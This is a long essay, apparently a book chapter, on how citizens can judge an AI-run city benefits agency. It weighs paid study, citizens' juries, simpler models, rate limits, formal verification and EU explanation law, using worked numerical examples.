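Keeping a system understandable takes effort. An engineer has to choose clear names, remove exceptions that no longer matter and write down why each rule exists. She does this largely because colleagues will read her work and complain if they can't follow it. If nobody reads it, she gains nothing from the effort, and each shortcut she takes makes the system harder for the next reader to understand. In the benefits agency, caseworkers used to ask why a family's payment had changed. If they had kept asking, the engineers would have had to keep the answer simple.

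Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how a software system has developed and what its team understands about how it works and can be changed. She contrasts it with technical debt, the messy code that a hurried team leaves behind. A team can have a lot of cognitive debt even if its code is tidy. By week seven or eight of a course, one of her student teams could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had designed the system as they had.

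Osmani's "comprehension debt" is nearly the same idea. It is the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands, and he attributes it mostly to speed. Senior engineers could once review code faster than juniors wrote it, and reviewing taught them how the system worked. Now a junior with an AI can produce code faster than a senior can check it properly. The code looks clean and passes its tests, so the senior approves it. Osmani thinks this debt often builds up without anyone deciding to take it on, which makes it partly radical ignorance.

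*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) gives the fullest description of how this happens. It analyses 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps in small teams and could use AI as they liked. Some put code into the project without understanding it and got stuck when they had to change it two weeks later. Some used AI that couldn't see the rest of the project, so its code didn't fit. Others came to rely on AI instead of reading documentation or working through errors, or didn't check its output. Ahmad calls this a "competence trap", because students turn to AI when they lack the knowledge they need to notice its mistakes. The paper adds that if a course gives marks only for working features, it is rational for students to skip understanding the code.

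These are self-reports from one course, and Ahmad doesn't count how often each pattern occurred. The evidence on experienced programmers is even weaker. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) mentions several who say they get lost in their own AI-assisted projects, including the developer Simon Willison. One of her critics replied that this is just bad engineering, which careful reviews and clear documentation would prevent. Storey agreed in principle but answered that AI makes adding code so easy that even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately.

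*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain in speed was gone after two months. The code's complexity rose by 41 percent and automatic warnings about possible faults by 30 percent, and these increases lasted. The paper estimates that the extra complexity and warnings then slowed the projects down. Nearly all of this happened with tools from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. The study also can't show that complexity grew because nobody was reading the code, since it didn't measure what people knew about it.

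### Ten percent a year

The agency's learning curve can be used to estimate roughly how long choice might take to turn into inability. In this case the agency is open and fairly simple, with a ceiling of 0.9 and a learning time of ten hours, and the city replaces its agents every four weeks. The caseworker can spare ten hours a week, so she has forty hours to study each version of the agents. At first she needs about fourteen hours to reach a 0.8 chance of judging a version correctly.

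Her skill at this kind of work, such as reading case files and applying the rules, falls by 10 percent a year if she doesn't practise, and her learning time rises in proportion. After $n$ years, the hours she needs to reach 0.8 are

$$\frac{10 \ln 4}{0.9^n}$$

which passes forty when $n$ is just over ten. The last column shows what happens if the engineers also let the agency become more complex, so that its learning time would rise by 20 percent a year even for someone in full practice.

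| Years without practice | Skill left | Hours needed | Hours needed if the agency also grows more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 73% | 19 | 33 |
| 5 | 59% | 23 | 58 |
| 10 | 35% | 40 | 246 |
| 15 | 21% | 67 | 1,037 |

With both changes, she runs out of time in under four years instead of ten. Paying her to study full time would give her 160 hours for each version. She would then run out of time in year 23 if only her skill declined, but in the middle of year nine if the agency also grew more complex.

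She would lose the motive before she lost the ability. If she had the deciding vote, with $5,000 at stake and her time worth $25 an hour, she would at first study until she reached 0.85. As her learning time grew, each hour would teach her less and she would stop sooner. After about six and a half years, reaching 0.8 would no longer be worth her time, although she could still do it for another three and a half years. After nearly twenty years she wouldn't start at all. An outsider would see the same behaviour in year eight as in year twelve, even though a bonus could still get her to 0.8 at ten hours a week in year eight but not in year twelve.

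People can also give up because they wrongly believe that effort is useless. If the schoolteacher tells her neighbours that she spent 500 hours on the agency and learned almost nothing, they may reasonably decide not to try, even if some of them could get access to files she never saw.

Ten percent a year is an invented rate, and the real one could be much higher. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines results from 457 reports, finds that people who don't use a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after 13 months. If the caseworker's skill halved every 13 months, she would run out of time in 20 months. But those figures are for skills with a physical component, and someone with a whole career of experience probably forgets more slowly than someone who has just finished a course.

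### Getting the skill back

People relearn faster than they learn, so the example is too gloomy in one respect. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students hadn't practised since, and had kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed and 60 percent of their gain in rated quality. On a second attempt a few minutes later, they were as fast as they had been after the course, but their quality had only partly recovered.

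The caseworker could similarly spend a few months rebuilding her ability to read a case file, which doesn't go out of date every four weeks as her knowledge of particular agents does. She could then start on the next version of the agents as quickly as she once did. Her inability becomes hard to reverse only if nobody is left to teach her and she has nothing to practise on, which is why anticipatory disinvestment matters more than one person's forgetting.

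AI might also shorten her learning time. If a good AI tutor halved it, that would make up for more than six years of declining skill. Some of Ahmad's students used AI this way, asking it to explain code or rewriting its code themselves before using it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that people can hand a lot of work to AI and still understand the result if they check and explain it, but that a single critical part nobody understands can cause serious trouble. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that help developers learn as they work. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

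Systems can become simpler as well as more complex. An AI that makes tangled code easy to write may also make it easy to untangle, provided that somebody wants to read the result and can tell whether the simpler version does the same thing.

No long-term evidence yet settles how often choosing not to learn becomes inability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the largest records of AI use contain millions of observations but don't show what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time but asked about their perceptions instead of testing their skills. Medicine has the same gap. According to *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, few studies set out to measure skill loss, and there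 is little data on experienced doctors. Researchers would need to follow experienced staff for several years, test them regularly without AI, and record over the same period how long a newcomer takes to learn the systems they are responsible for.

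## Paying people to pay attention

The city could try to prevent this decline by subsidising attention, which means giving residents money, time or support to learn about the agency. It might offer a prize for passing a test, a paid day off, a seat on a jury or a course at work. With such payments, Downs's inequality becomes

$$p \times B \times \Delta q + R \times \Delta s > c - w$$

The earlier terms keep their meanings, so $p$ is still a resident's chance of deciding the outcome. $R$ is a prize for passing a test, $\Delta s$ is the increase in her chance of passing if she studies, and $w$ is pay for her time.

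In the referendum, ten hours of study was worth about a tenth of a cent to her, so nearly all of her motive to study would have to come from the new terms or from a much larger $p$. A prize gets her to learn whatever is on the test, which may not improve her judgement of the agency. Compensation for her time pays her to attend, whether or not she listens. A seat on a jury raises $p$. Any of these offers would also make the bus driver aware of the agency.

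### A thousand dollars for 90 percent

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2013) replacing civics lessons with an annual Voter Achievement Test on politics, economics and policy. Anyone could take it for free. A score of 90 percent or more would earn $1,000, a score in the 80s $500 and a score in the 70s $100. Students forget their civics lessons, but people who could earn the money every year would have a reason to remember what they learned.

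Prior and Lupia got better quiz results by paying a dollar per correct answer, so prizes this large would probably teach people many facts. Gibbons notes that Lupia has also discussed paying people to pass civics exams. But Caplan's scale rewards improvement unevenly. One more mark is worth $400 to someone on 79 percent and nothing to someone on 85 percent, and a person who expects to score 50 has little reason to start studying.

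Some of Caplan's readers objected that the money would go to people who were already well educated. Writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin expected poorer people to learn more from the scheme than richer ones, because $500 matters more to them. He also pointed out that nobody would lose the vote by failing, as people did under the old literacy tests. Both sides could be right, because poorer people would have more reason to try for the prize, but those who start with less knowledge would have to study longer without knowing whether they would win. Paying for each correct answer would reduce that risk.

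The more serious objection is that the test could be biased. Caplan thought a national test would attract so much scrutiny that people would notice any slant, and that existing civics lessons are slanted anyway. Somin replied in The Volokh Conspiracy that politicians in office would try to slant the test towards their own party, and that the prizes would make this worse because people would learn the slanted material instead of ignoring it. He had outlined a similar scheme in his book but did not endorse it, because he doubted that any real government would run it fairly.

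If the city wrote a test on the benefits agency, the official answer might be that the agency rarely makes mistakes. A resident who knew about the wrongful refusals would have to give an answer they knew was wrong to win the prize. An annual test would also go out of date if the city replaced its agents every four weeks, because questions written in January would describe agents that were gone by February.

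### A holiday for talking about politics

The law professor Bruce Ackerman and the political scientist James Fishkin would pay people to discuss politics instead of testing them on it. Ackerman's *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?* describes their proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday two weeks before major elections. Citizens would watch the candidates debate on television, then spend an hour in groups of fifteen listing questions the candidates had left unanswered. They would put these questions to local party representatives at an assembly of 500 people, then repeat the process after lunch.

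Ackerman estimates that running the venues would cost about $2 billion if 50 to 70 million Americans came. The Center for American Progress's *Deliberation Day* puts the payment at $150 a person, which would add $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion. Ackerman would move Presidents' Day from February to late October so that the country wouldn't lose an extra day of work.

The big advantage of a discussion over a test is that no official decides everything people will learn. If the schoolteacher and the bus driver were in the same group, she could tell him about her brother's rent support, which the city might never have put in a test.

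But each subject would get very little time. An hour on the open and fairly simple agency would raise a resident's chance of judging it correctly from 0.50 to 0.54, and the resident would also need time for taxes, schools and foreign policy. Somin (2010) argued in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* that the modern state is so large and complex that even a substantial gain in knowledge would not be enough for most voters.

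Ackerman's model for Deliberation Day is the American jury, whose members start out knowing nothing about a case and usually reach a sensible verdict. But a juror has more influence as one of twelve people deciding a verdict than a participant has as one of tens of millions of voters. The $150 gives participants a reason to attend but little reason to concentrate, unless they want to impress the other fourteen people in their group.

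### Training the staff

Governments can also make employers pay for learning. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required "providers", which supply AI systems, and "deployers", which use them, to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The EU weakened this duty in 2026. A&amp;O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a compromise between the Council, which wanted a purely voluntary model, and the Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive one.

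The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. The new rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

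The official reasons were that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A strict duty would also run into Downs's objection to compelling voters to inform themselves, because inspectors enforcing a guaranteed level of literacy would have to measure what each employee knew and decide how much was enough. Under the new duty, they may need to check little more than a training plan and an attendance list, so a firm could comply even if its staff learned almost nothing.

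If the benefits agency were in Europe, Article 4 would cover its engineers and reviewers but not the schoolteacher or the bus driver. A good general course might make a reviewer more suspicious of an AI's confident answers, but she would still have to study the agency's own decisions to find out whether its agents underpay large families.

### A hundred residents instead of a million

Paying a million residents $250 each for ten hours of study would cost the city $250 million, while paying a jury of 100 residents chosen by lot would cost $25,000, plus the cost of rooms, experts and people to run the discussions. In the open and fairly simple version of the agency, each juror would have a 0.75 chance of judging it correctly after studying. If the jurors' mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, so paying everybody else to study too would add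 almost no accuracy.

Each juror would also have far more influence than a voter. If the other 99 jurors voted as if by coin toss, she would have about an 8 percent chance of changing the verdict, compared with one in a million in the referendum. Even then, her first hour of study would be worth only about $15 to her, and she values an hour of her time at $25. She therefore needs the pay to take part, and her influence gives her a reason to listen once she is there. With fewer than about forty people on the jury, jurors would have reason to study even without pay.

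The jury does less well when the agency is harder to understand. The table shows the chance of a correct judgement after ten hours.

| Version of the agency | One juror | Majority of 100, if mistakes are independent | Majority of 100, if all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fairly simple | 0.75 | Over 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Opaque | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Complex | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

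The 0.90 for the opaque agency is probably far too high, because jurors who all lack the same files would tend to make the same mistakes. For the complex agency, the city could pay jurors to study longer. A hundred jurors who studied for 500 hours each would reach 0.75 individually, for $1.25 million. That is half a percent of what ten hours for everyone would cost, but the jurors would need about three months of full-time work, and the agency would have to stay the same during that time.

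Apart from any pay, a jury can give its members access to confidential records. The city can't publish the case files of families on benefits, but it could let 100 jurors read them under a duty of confidentiality, which would raise those jurors' learning ceiling from 0.6 to 0.9. The schoolteacher would gain much more from a seat on such a jury than from any prize.

### Juries and assemblies on AI

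In earlier work from the UK, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two five-day juries of 18 people each. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with ones that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but in the other cases they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more.

The organisers had told the jurors how accurate and how explainable each system was, so the jurors could decide what mattered most without investigating any system themselves. Residents could likewise decide whether a benefits agency should accept a few more errors in return for clearer refusal letters. To find out how many errors the agency makes, they would need its files and much more time.

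More recent assemblies have also mostly dealt with policy choices. In Ireland, 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They wanted strong regulation and AI that always works alongside humans. A Belgian panel of 60 citizens spent three months on AI in general in early 2024 and addressed its conclusions to Belgian and European decision-makers, according to Missions Publiques (2024).

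EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail an assembly of forty people from French-speaking Switzerland, who met for four days in November 2025. They spent much of the first weekend listening to experts and politicians and choosing issues, and the second drafting 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit AI for good practice. The participants did not audit any system, and could hardly have done so in four days.

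The report contains no test of what the participants learned. In an exit survey, 39 participants rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and said, on average, that they had become more favourable to AI. A professor at the centre that organised and helped fund the assembly gave the opening lecture. The participants may have become more favourable because they learned the facts or because the centre won them over, and the survey can't show which.

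Deliberative polls are better suited to measuring learning. The organisers ask participants the same questions about their knowledge and opinions before and after a discussion, and usually compare them with a control group. Ackerman says that people greatly increase their understanding in these polls, and that opinion swings of 10 percent are common. One such experiment, by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, asked people about using AI to place refugees, move people from welfare into work and decide on parole. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page reports that participants became more supportive of AI after learning more about these uses. The control group makes it unlikely that outside news caused the change, but it can't show whether the briefing left out information that would have reversed it.

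People in these discussions seem to respond to reasons. *Beyond Polarization*, a study from January 2026, found that a group's opinion tended to shift towards positions its members had supported in discussion, and that the link was stronger when they had justified those positions well. Novel arguments had no such effect. This is encouraging for a jury with a fair briefing, but less so when only one member has noticed something the briefing left out.

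The poll closest to the benefits agency case took place in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. Colorado's legislature had already delayed enforcement of the law until 30 June 2026, and by March a state work group had approved a framework for changing it, according to Government Technology. It isn't clear that the poll influenced this.

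A month later, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should develop AI agents. Stanford FSI says Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash were involved. These companies build or use such systems, so they could act on the results directly, but they also have an interest in what the public concludes.

None of these groups could make a binding decision. Influence over advice is worth less than influence over a decision, which is partly why the retired caseworker ignores the files. If officials followed a jury's advice one time in ten, a juror's 8 percent chance of changing the outcome would fall to 0.8 percent, and her first hour of study would be worth about $1.50 to her. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has since made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly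 on AI. It would matter to participants if the government also promised to answer each of their proposals.

### Why the other residents should believe a jury

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Solutions to the Problem of Political Ignorance*, Somin (2022) distinguishes remedies that give more power to people who know more from remedies that make the general public more competent. A citizens' jury does a little of both, since it gives influence to a few people but chooses them by lot and teaches them afterwards. The other 999,900 residents know no more about the agency than before, and now have to decide whether to trust the jury.

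This should be easier than judging the agency, because a resident only needs to know whether the jurors were reasonably typical, saw the right evidence and had no reason to favour one side. But she still has almost no chance of deciding the referendum, so she won't spend long on those questions either.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to get a typical group. The organisers sent 7,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses, received 734 replies and found 177 people willing to attend for four days, or 2.5 percent of those invited. They drew 40 of these at random, with weights to bring the group closer to the population. This worked fairly well for education, reducing the share with a university-level degree from 49 percent of the volunteers to 37.5 percent of the final group. But weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. The organisers suspected that the subject had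 put off people who felt they knew little about AI, and these are the people the city would most like to inform.

A jury on the benefits agency would also probably convince more people if a university ran it than if the company that sells the agents did. In the survey that came with the Swiss invitation, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities, and 10 percent trusted technology companies. The high marks for neutrality in the exit survey are weak evidence for outsiders, because the participants who gave them had spent four days with the organisers and had nothing to compare them with.

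The city could also hold two juries, with different organisers and separate briefings. Suppose each briefing has a one in five chance of leaving out something important, and that a jury reaches the wrong verdict when this happens and the right one otherwise. A single jury would be wrong 20 percent of the time. Two juries would agree 68 percent of the time, and when they agreed they would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. When they disagreed, residents would know that one of the briefings had left out something important. The second jury would cost another $25,000, but it would add almost nothing if both groups heard the same experts.

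A verdict would still go out of date when the city replaced its agents. With a new version every four weeks, the city would need thirteen pairs of juries a year, which would cost $650,000. A city of a million people could afford that, but it might struggle to find 2,600 willing jurors every year. At the Swiss acceptance rate of 2.5 percent, it would have to write to 104,000 people, about a tenth of its residents.

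Residents would also have more reason to trust a jury with a record of finding faults. The jurors could take the test with hidden faults before they looked at the real agency, and the city could publish how many copies they judged correctly. A resident could read "18 out of 20" in the few seconds she was willing to spend. The schoolteacher, with her several hundred decision letters, could suggest faults the engineers wouldn't think of.

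## Making systems simpler, slower or easier to check

No amount of money would get the schoolteacher access to the files that the city keeps closed to her, or give her 690 hours with agents that the city replaces every four weeks. The city could change the agency instead. If the rules or the software were simpler, she would need less time to learn them. If the city changed the software less often, what she learned would stay true for longer. The city could also demand proof that the agency has a specific property, such as never paying less than the rules allow, and she could rely on that proof without knowing how the software works.

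### Simpler models and simpler rules

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for simpler software in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A person can follow an interpretable model directly; a short list of rules is one example. Rudin discussed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well for defendants in one Florida county.

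Rudin objected to keeping the complicated model and adding an explanation, which is in effect a second, simpler model of the first. The explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, and if they never disagreed, an agency wouldn't need the complicated one. She suggested that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been, so that the city could at least see what it gained from its agents' complexity.

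Later work mostly supports her on accuracy, at least for data that fits in a table. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine learning models on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off. But the benefits agents also read letters, payslips and appeals, which no existing list of three rules can do.

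The city could have a language model read the documents and fill in a form with about twenty facts, such as the rent and the number of children, and have a short program calculate the payment from the form. Even though nobody could follow how the model had read the documents, a claimant could quickly see that the form listed two children instead of three.

Such a change would shorten the time it takes to learn how the system works. It would also increase how much people could learn about the agency if machine learning had made it opaque, but it wouldn't help against secrecy, since a company can keep even a few simple rules secret. Software also can't be much simpler than the law it applies, so a program that faithfully follows a thousand pages of benefit rules will take a long time to learn too. American schools in poor areas can avoid this problem by giving free meals to every pupil without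 applications, which leaves almost no decisions to get wrong.

People don't always find simple models easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) tested how well people could anticipate and interpret the output of models for two public policy problems. Participants understood black-box models about as well as interpretable ones, possibly because more detail about a model confused them. So before the city pays for a simpler agency, it should test whether residents are better at judging it.

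### Slower changes and slower decisions

Even a full-time auditor can't keep up with the complex agency, because she needs about seventeen weeks to learn it and its agents are replaced every four weeks. If the city allowed new agents only twice a year, she would have nearly nine weeks left to use what she had learned. The same limit would hardly help her in the open and simple agency, which she can learn in less than two days, and it would leave faults in place for longer.

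The city could exempt small corrections from the freeze. Someone would have to police the exemption, because the company that sells the agents could call almost any change a correction.

Limits on how fast a system acts can give people time to respond before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Stock exchanges have long used them. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic pause stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause was too short for anyone to work out the cause, which took regulators months, but it gave buyers time to return. American exchanges now generally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day.

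Trading halts can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets closed early twice in the first week, and regulators dropped the rule. Many observers thought it had made investors rush to sell before trading stopped.

The benefits agency could limit only refusals, since those are the decisions that do harm. Payments would still go out at once. If the agents normally refused about 40 families a day, the city could make them stop at 100 until a person had looked at the cases. A fault that would have caused a thousand refusals in a minute would then cause at most 100. The limit wouldn't catch a fault that caused ten wrongful refusals a day, so someone would still have to study the decisions to find it.

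### Proofs instead of understanding

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with a proof that a computer can check. It used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

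Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proving code correct much cheaper. It doesn't matter if the AI writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it, and he would prefer AI code with such a proof to handwritten code.

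But "correct" only means that the program has the property somebody wrote down. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of software verification. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a chip can run, and its proof establishes that the chip's code does what the original code does. If a programmer's code underpays large families, the code CompCert produces will underpay them too.

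The properties in the October project also had limits. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covered only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't rule out crashes on longer inputs or wrong answers.

For the benefits agency, a more useful property to prove would be that every household of up to eight people gets exactly the amount in the rule book. Somebody would have to translate the rule book into formal language. If the translator left out children over sixteen, the checker would still accept the proof, even though the agency would underpay those families. The volunteers who examined the Riemann proof had to rule out the same kind of mistake. Somebody like the retired caseworker would be the right person to read the formal rules, with help from someone who knows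 the notation.

She would have much less to learn than if she had to understand the software. Suppose the formal rules took her ten hours and the software would have taken 5,000. She would have to learn the rules only once, because the city could require every new version of the payment program to pass the same check. An auditor could also run the check on secret code and publish only the property and the result. A proof can therefore let people check software that is complex, changes quickly and is in some cases secret, but only for the property the proof covers.

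Nobody can prove that a language model will read every handwritten payslip correctly, because nobody can write down in formal terms what every correct reading would be. The city would have to test that part on samples. If auditors redid 300 randomly chosen cases and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that the agents got fewer than 1 percent of cases wrong, since

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

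They would need the original documents and a good knowledge of the benefit rules, but no knowledge of language models. The result would hold only until the city changed the agents.

### More information or a simpler system

Legislators often make organisations disclose more about a complicated product instead of making the product simpler. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of his book with Carl Schneider, Ben-Shahar thinks mandated disclosure may be the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law. Companies accept it because they prefer it to other kinds of regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that people who lack expertise will not be "able or willing" to use complex information. They don't try to separate inability from unwillingness, since either is enough for their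 argument.

Their main example is mortgage paperwork. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, designed a clearer form that did well in experiments. But a real borrower gets at least 50 forms at signing, often more than a hundred pages, and the Bureau's is only one of them. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture. Each new form uses up some of it, and lawmakers don't consider how much is left for the others.

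Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that simplification has mostly failed too, but their example of the Bureau's mortgage form counts against simpler descriptions more than against simpler products. The Bureau simplified the form, but the mortgage it described was as complicated as before. If the law allowed only three standard mortgages, borrowers could learn about them from friends or the newspaper, and most of the hundred pages would be unnecessary.

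Other contributors to The Regulatory Review thought the two had overreached, because disclosure often seems to work. One contributor agreed that disclosure fails, but called it a fig leaf for a society that hasn't regulated its markets.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that experts who digest information for others don't need disclosure laws to do their work. That may be true of a magazine that reviews phones, which can buy a phone and test it, but a claimants' group can't buy and test the system a benefits agency uses. In Michigan, the ACLU had to file a records request for the food-aid tool's error rates, and public records laws are themselves a kind of mandated disclosure. Such figures can be useful even if only one resident in ten thousand reads them, as long as that person tells the others.

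### Whom an explanation helps

Suppose the agency told the schoolteacher's brother that he would have kept his rent support if his income had been $60 a month lower. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. He could ask for fewer shifts and get his support back, but he still wouldn't know why the limit was set at that level, or whether the agency applied it to everyone.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state power over how they live. They have to take the explanation on trust, and the system's designers choose which of many possible changes to mention. Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents to move house or stop drinking if they want to keep their child. Parents who obeyed would also make the algorithm's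 predictions more accurate, which would make it harder to reform.

Disclosing how the model works has a different drawback, because it gives the public too much technical detail and too little help interpreting it. Experts have to explain it, and they often come from the companies that build the tools. Pamuk concludes that transparency mostly empowers these experts, who also end up deciding what counts as a fair or biased result.

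She would keep transparency but add what she calls system-level justification. Officials would have to defend in public what a system is for, what it optimises, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. At the benefits agency, they might have to explain why they measured success by an official error rate that leaves out wrongful refusals. A resident could judge their answer without knowing computer science.

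This would give residents much of what they need to decide whether the agency serves its purpose. They would still depend on whoever checked the officials' figures, but people depend on experts for most things. The city could at least choose experts who don't work for the seller.

Counterfactual explanations may also be more useful to a group than Pamuk allows. Each letter covers only one person's case, but if five hundred claimants pooled theirs, they would have evidence about the whole agency and might notice that the income limit was lower for families with four children.

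### What European law requires

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

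The Court decided that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company couldn't use its system's complexity as an excuse. But the Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of explanation that worries Pamuk.

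An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive more, including the formula and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With the list, she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave her no automatic right to other people's data or to trade secrets. According to its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give such material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it she may see.

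The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages give the current wording. The dates in the table are for a new benefits system.

| Provision | What it requires | Who receives it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A design that makes the output interpretable, with instructions covering accuracy and known risks | The organisation that uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
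| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | The staff assigned to oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of how a fully automated decision used her data | The person affected | Already applies |

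The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the first two duties. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The duties apply earlier if a system's design changes significantly after the relevant start date. An agency that kept replacing its agents would probably come under the Act sooner than one that left an old system unchanged.

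The amendments didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But a Council of the EU working paper notes that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so people probably can't use Article 86 to ask about any decision until December 2027.

Even then, the right to an explanation in Article 86 may not add much. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that the similar right in the GDPR limits its importance. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives a person the same right. It could still help where a human officially makes the decision on the basis of an AI's output, since the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups,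 calls for official guidelines that require explanations good enough for people to spot a breach of the law. It warns that the right could become a formality without them.

None of these provisions requires a simple system. Articles 13 and 14 come closest because they govern how providers design AI, but a system's operation only has to be "sufficiently" transparent. A provider could probably comply by adding good instructions and interpretation tools to a very complex model. Article 13 also requires providers to state a system's expected lifetime and how often it needs maintenance, but it doesn't set a minimum lifetime. Both articles help the agency and its staff, who would have to use what they learned for the schoolteacher to benefit.

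Article 86 and the GDPR require a clear explanation of a decision but do not limit how complicated the system behind it can be. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse might push some companies towards simpler systems, but most will probably find it easier to tell people which change in their data would have reversed the decision.

### Which remedy for which cause

Either kind of remedy can fail if the city uses it alone. The table compares ten hours of paid study with a remedy for whatever else prevents residents from understanding the agency. The figures are a resident's chance of judging the agency correctly, which starts at 0.50, assuming she studies only if the city pays her.

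| What stands in the way | Ten paid hours alone | Other remedy | Other remedy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reward for studying an open, simple agency | 0.75 | None needed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Closed files (ceiling of 0.55) | 0.53 | Open the files | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Complexity (learning time of 5,000 hours) | 0.50 | Cut the learning time to ten hours | 0.50 | 0.75 |
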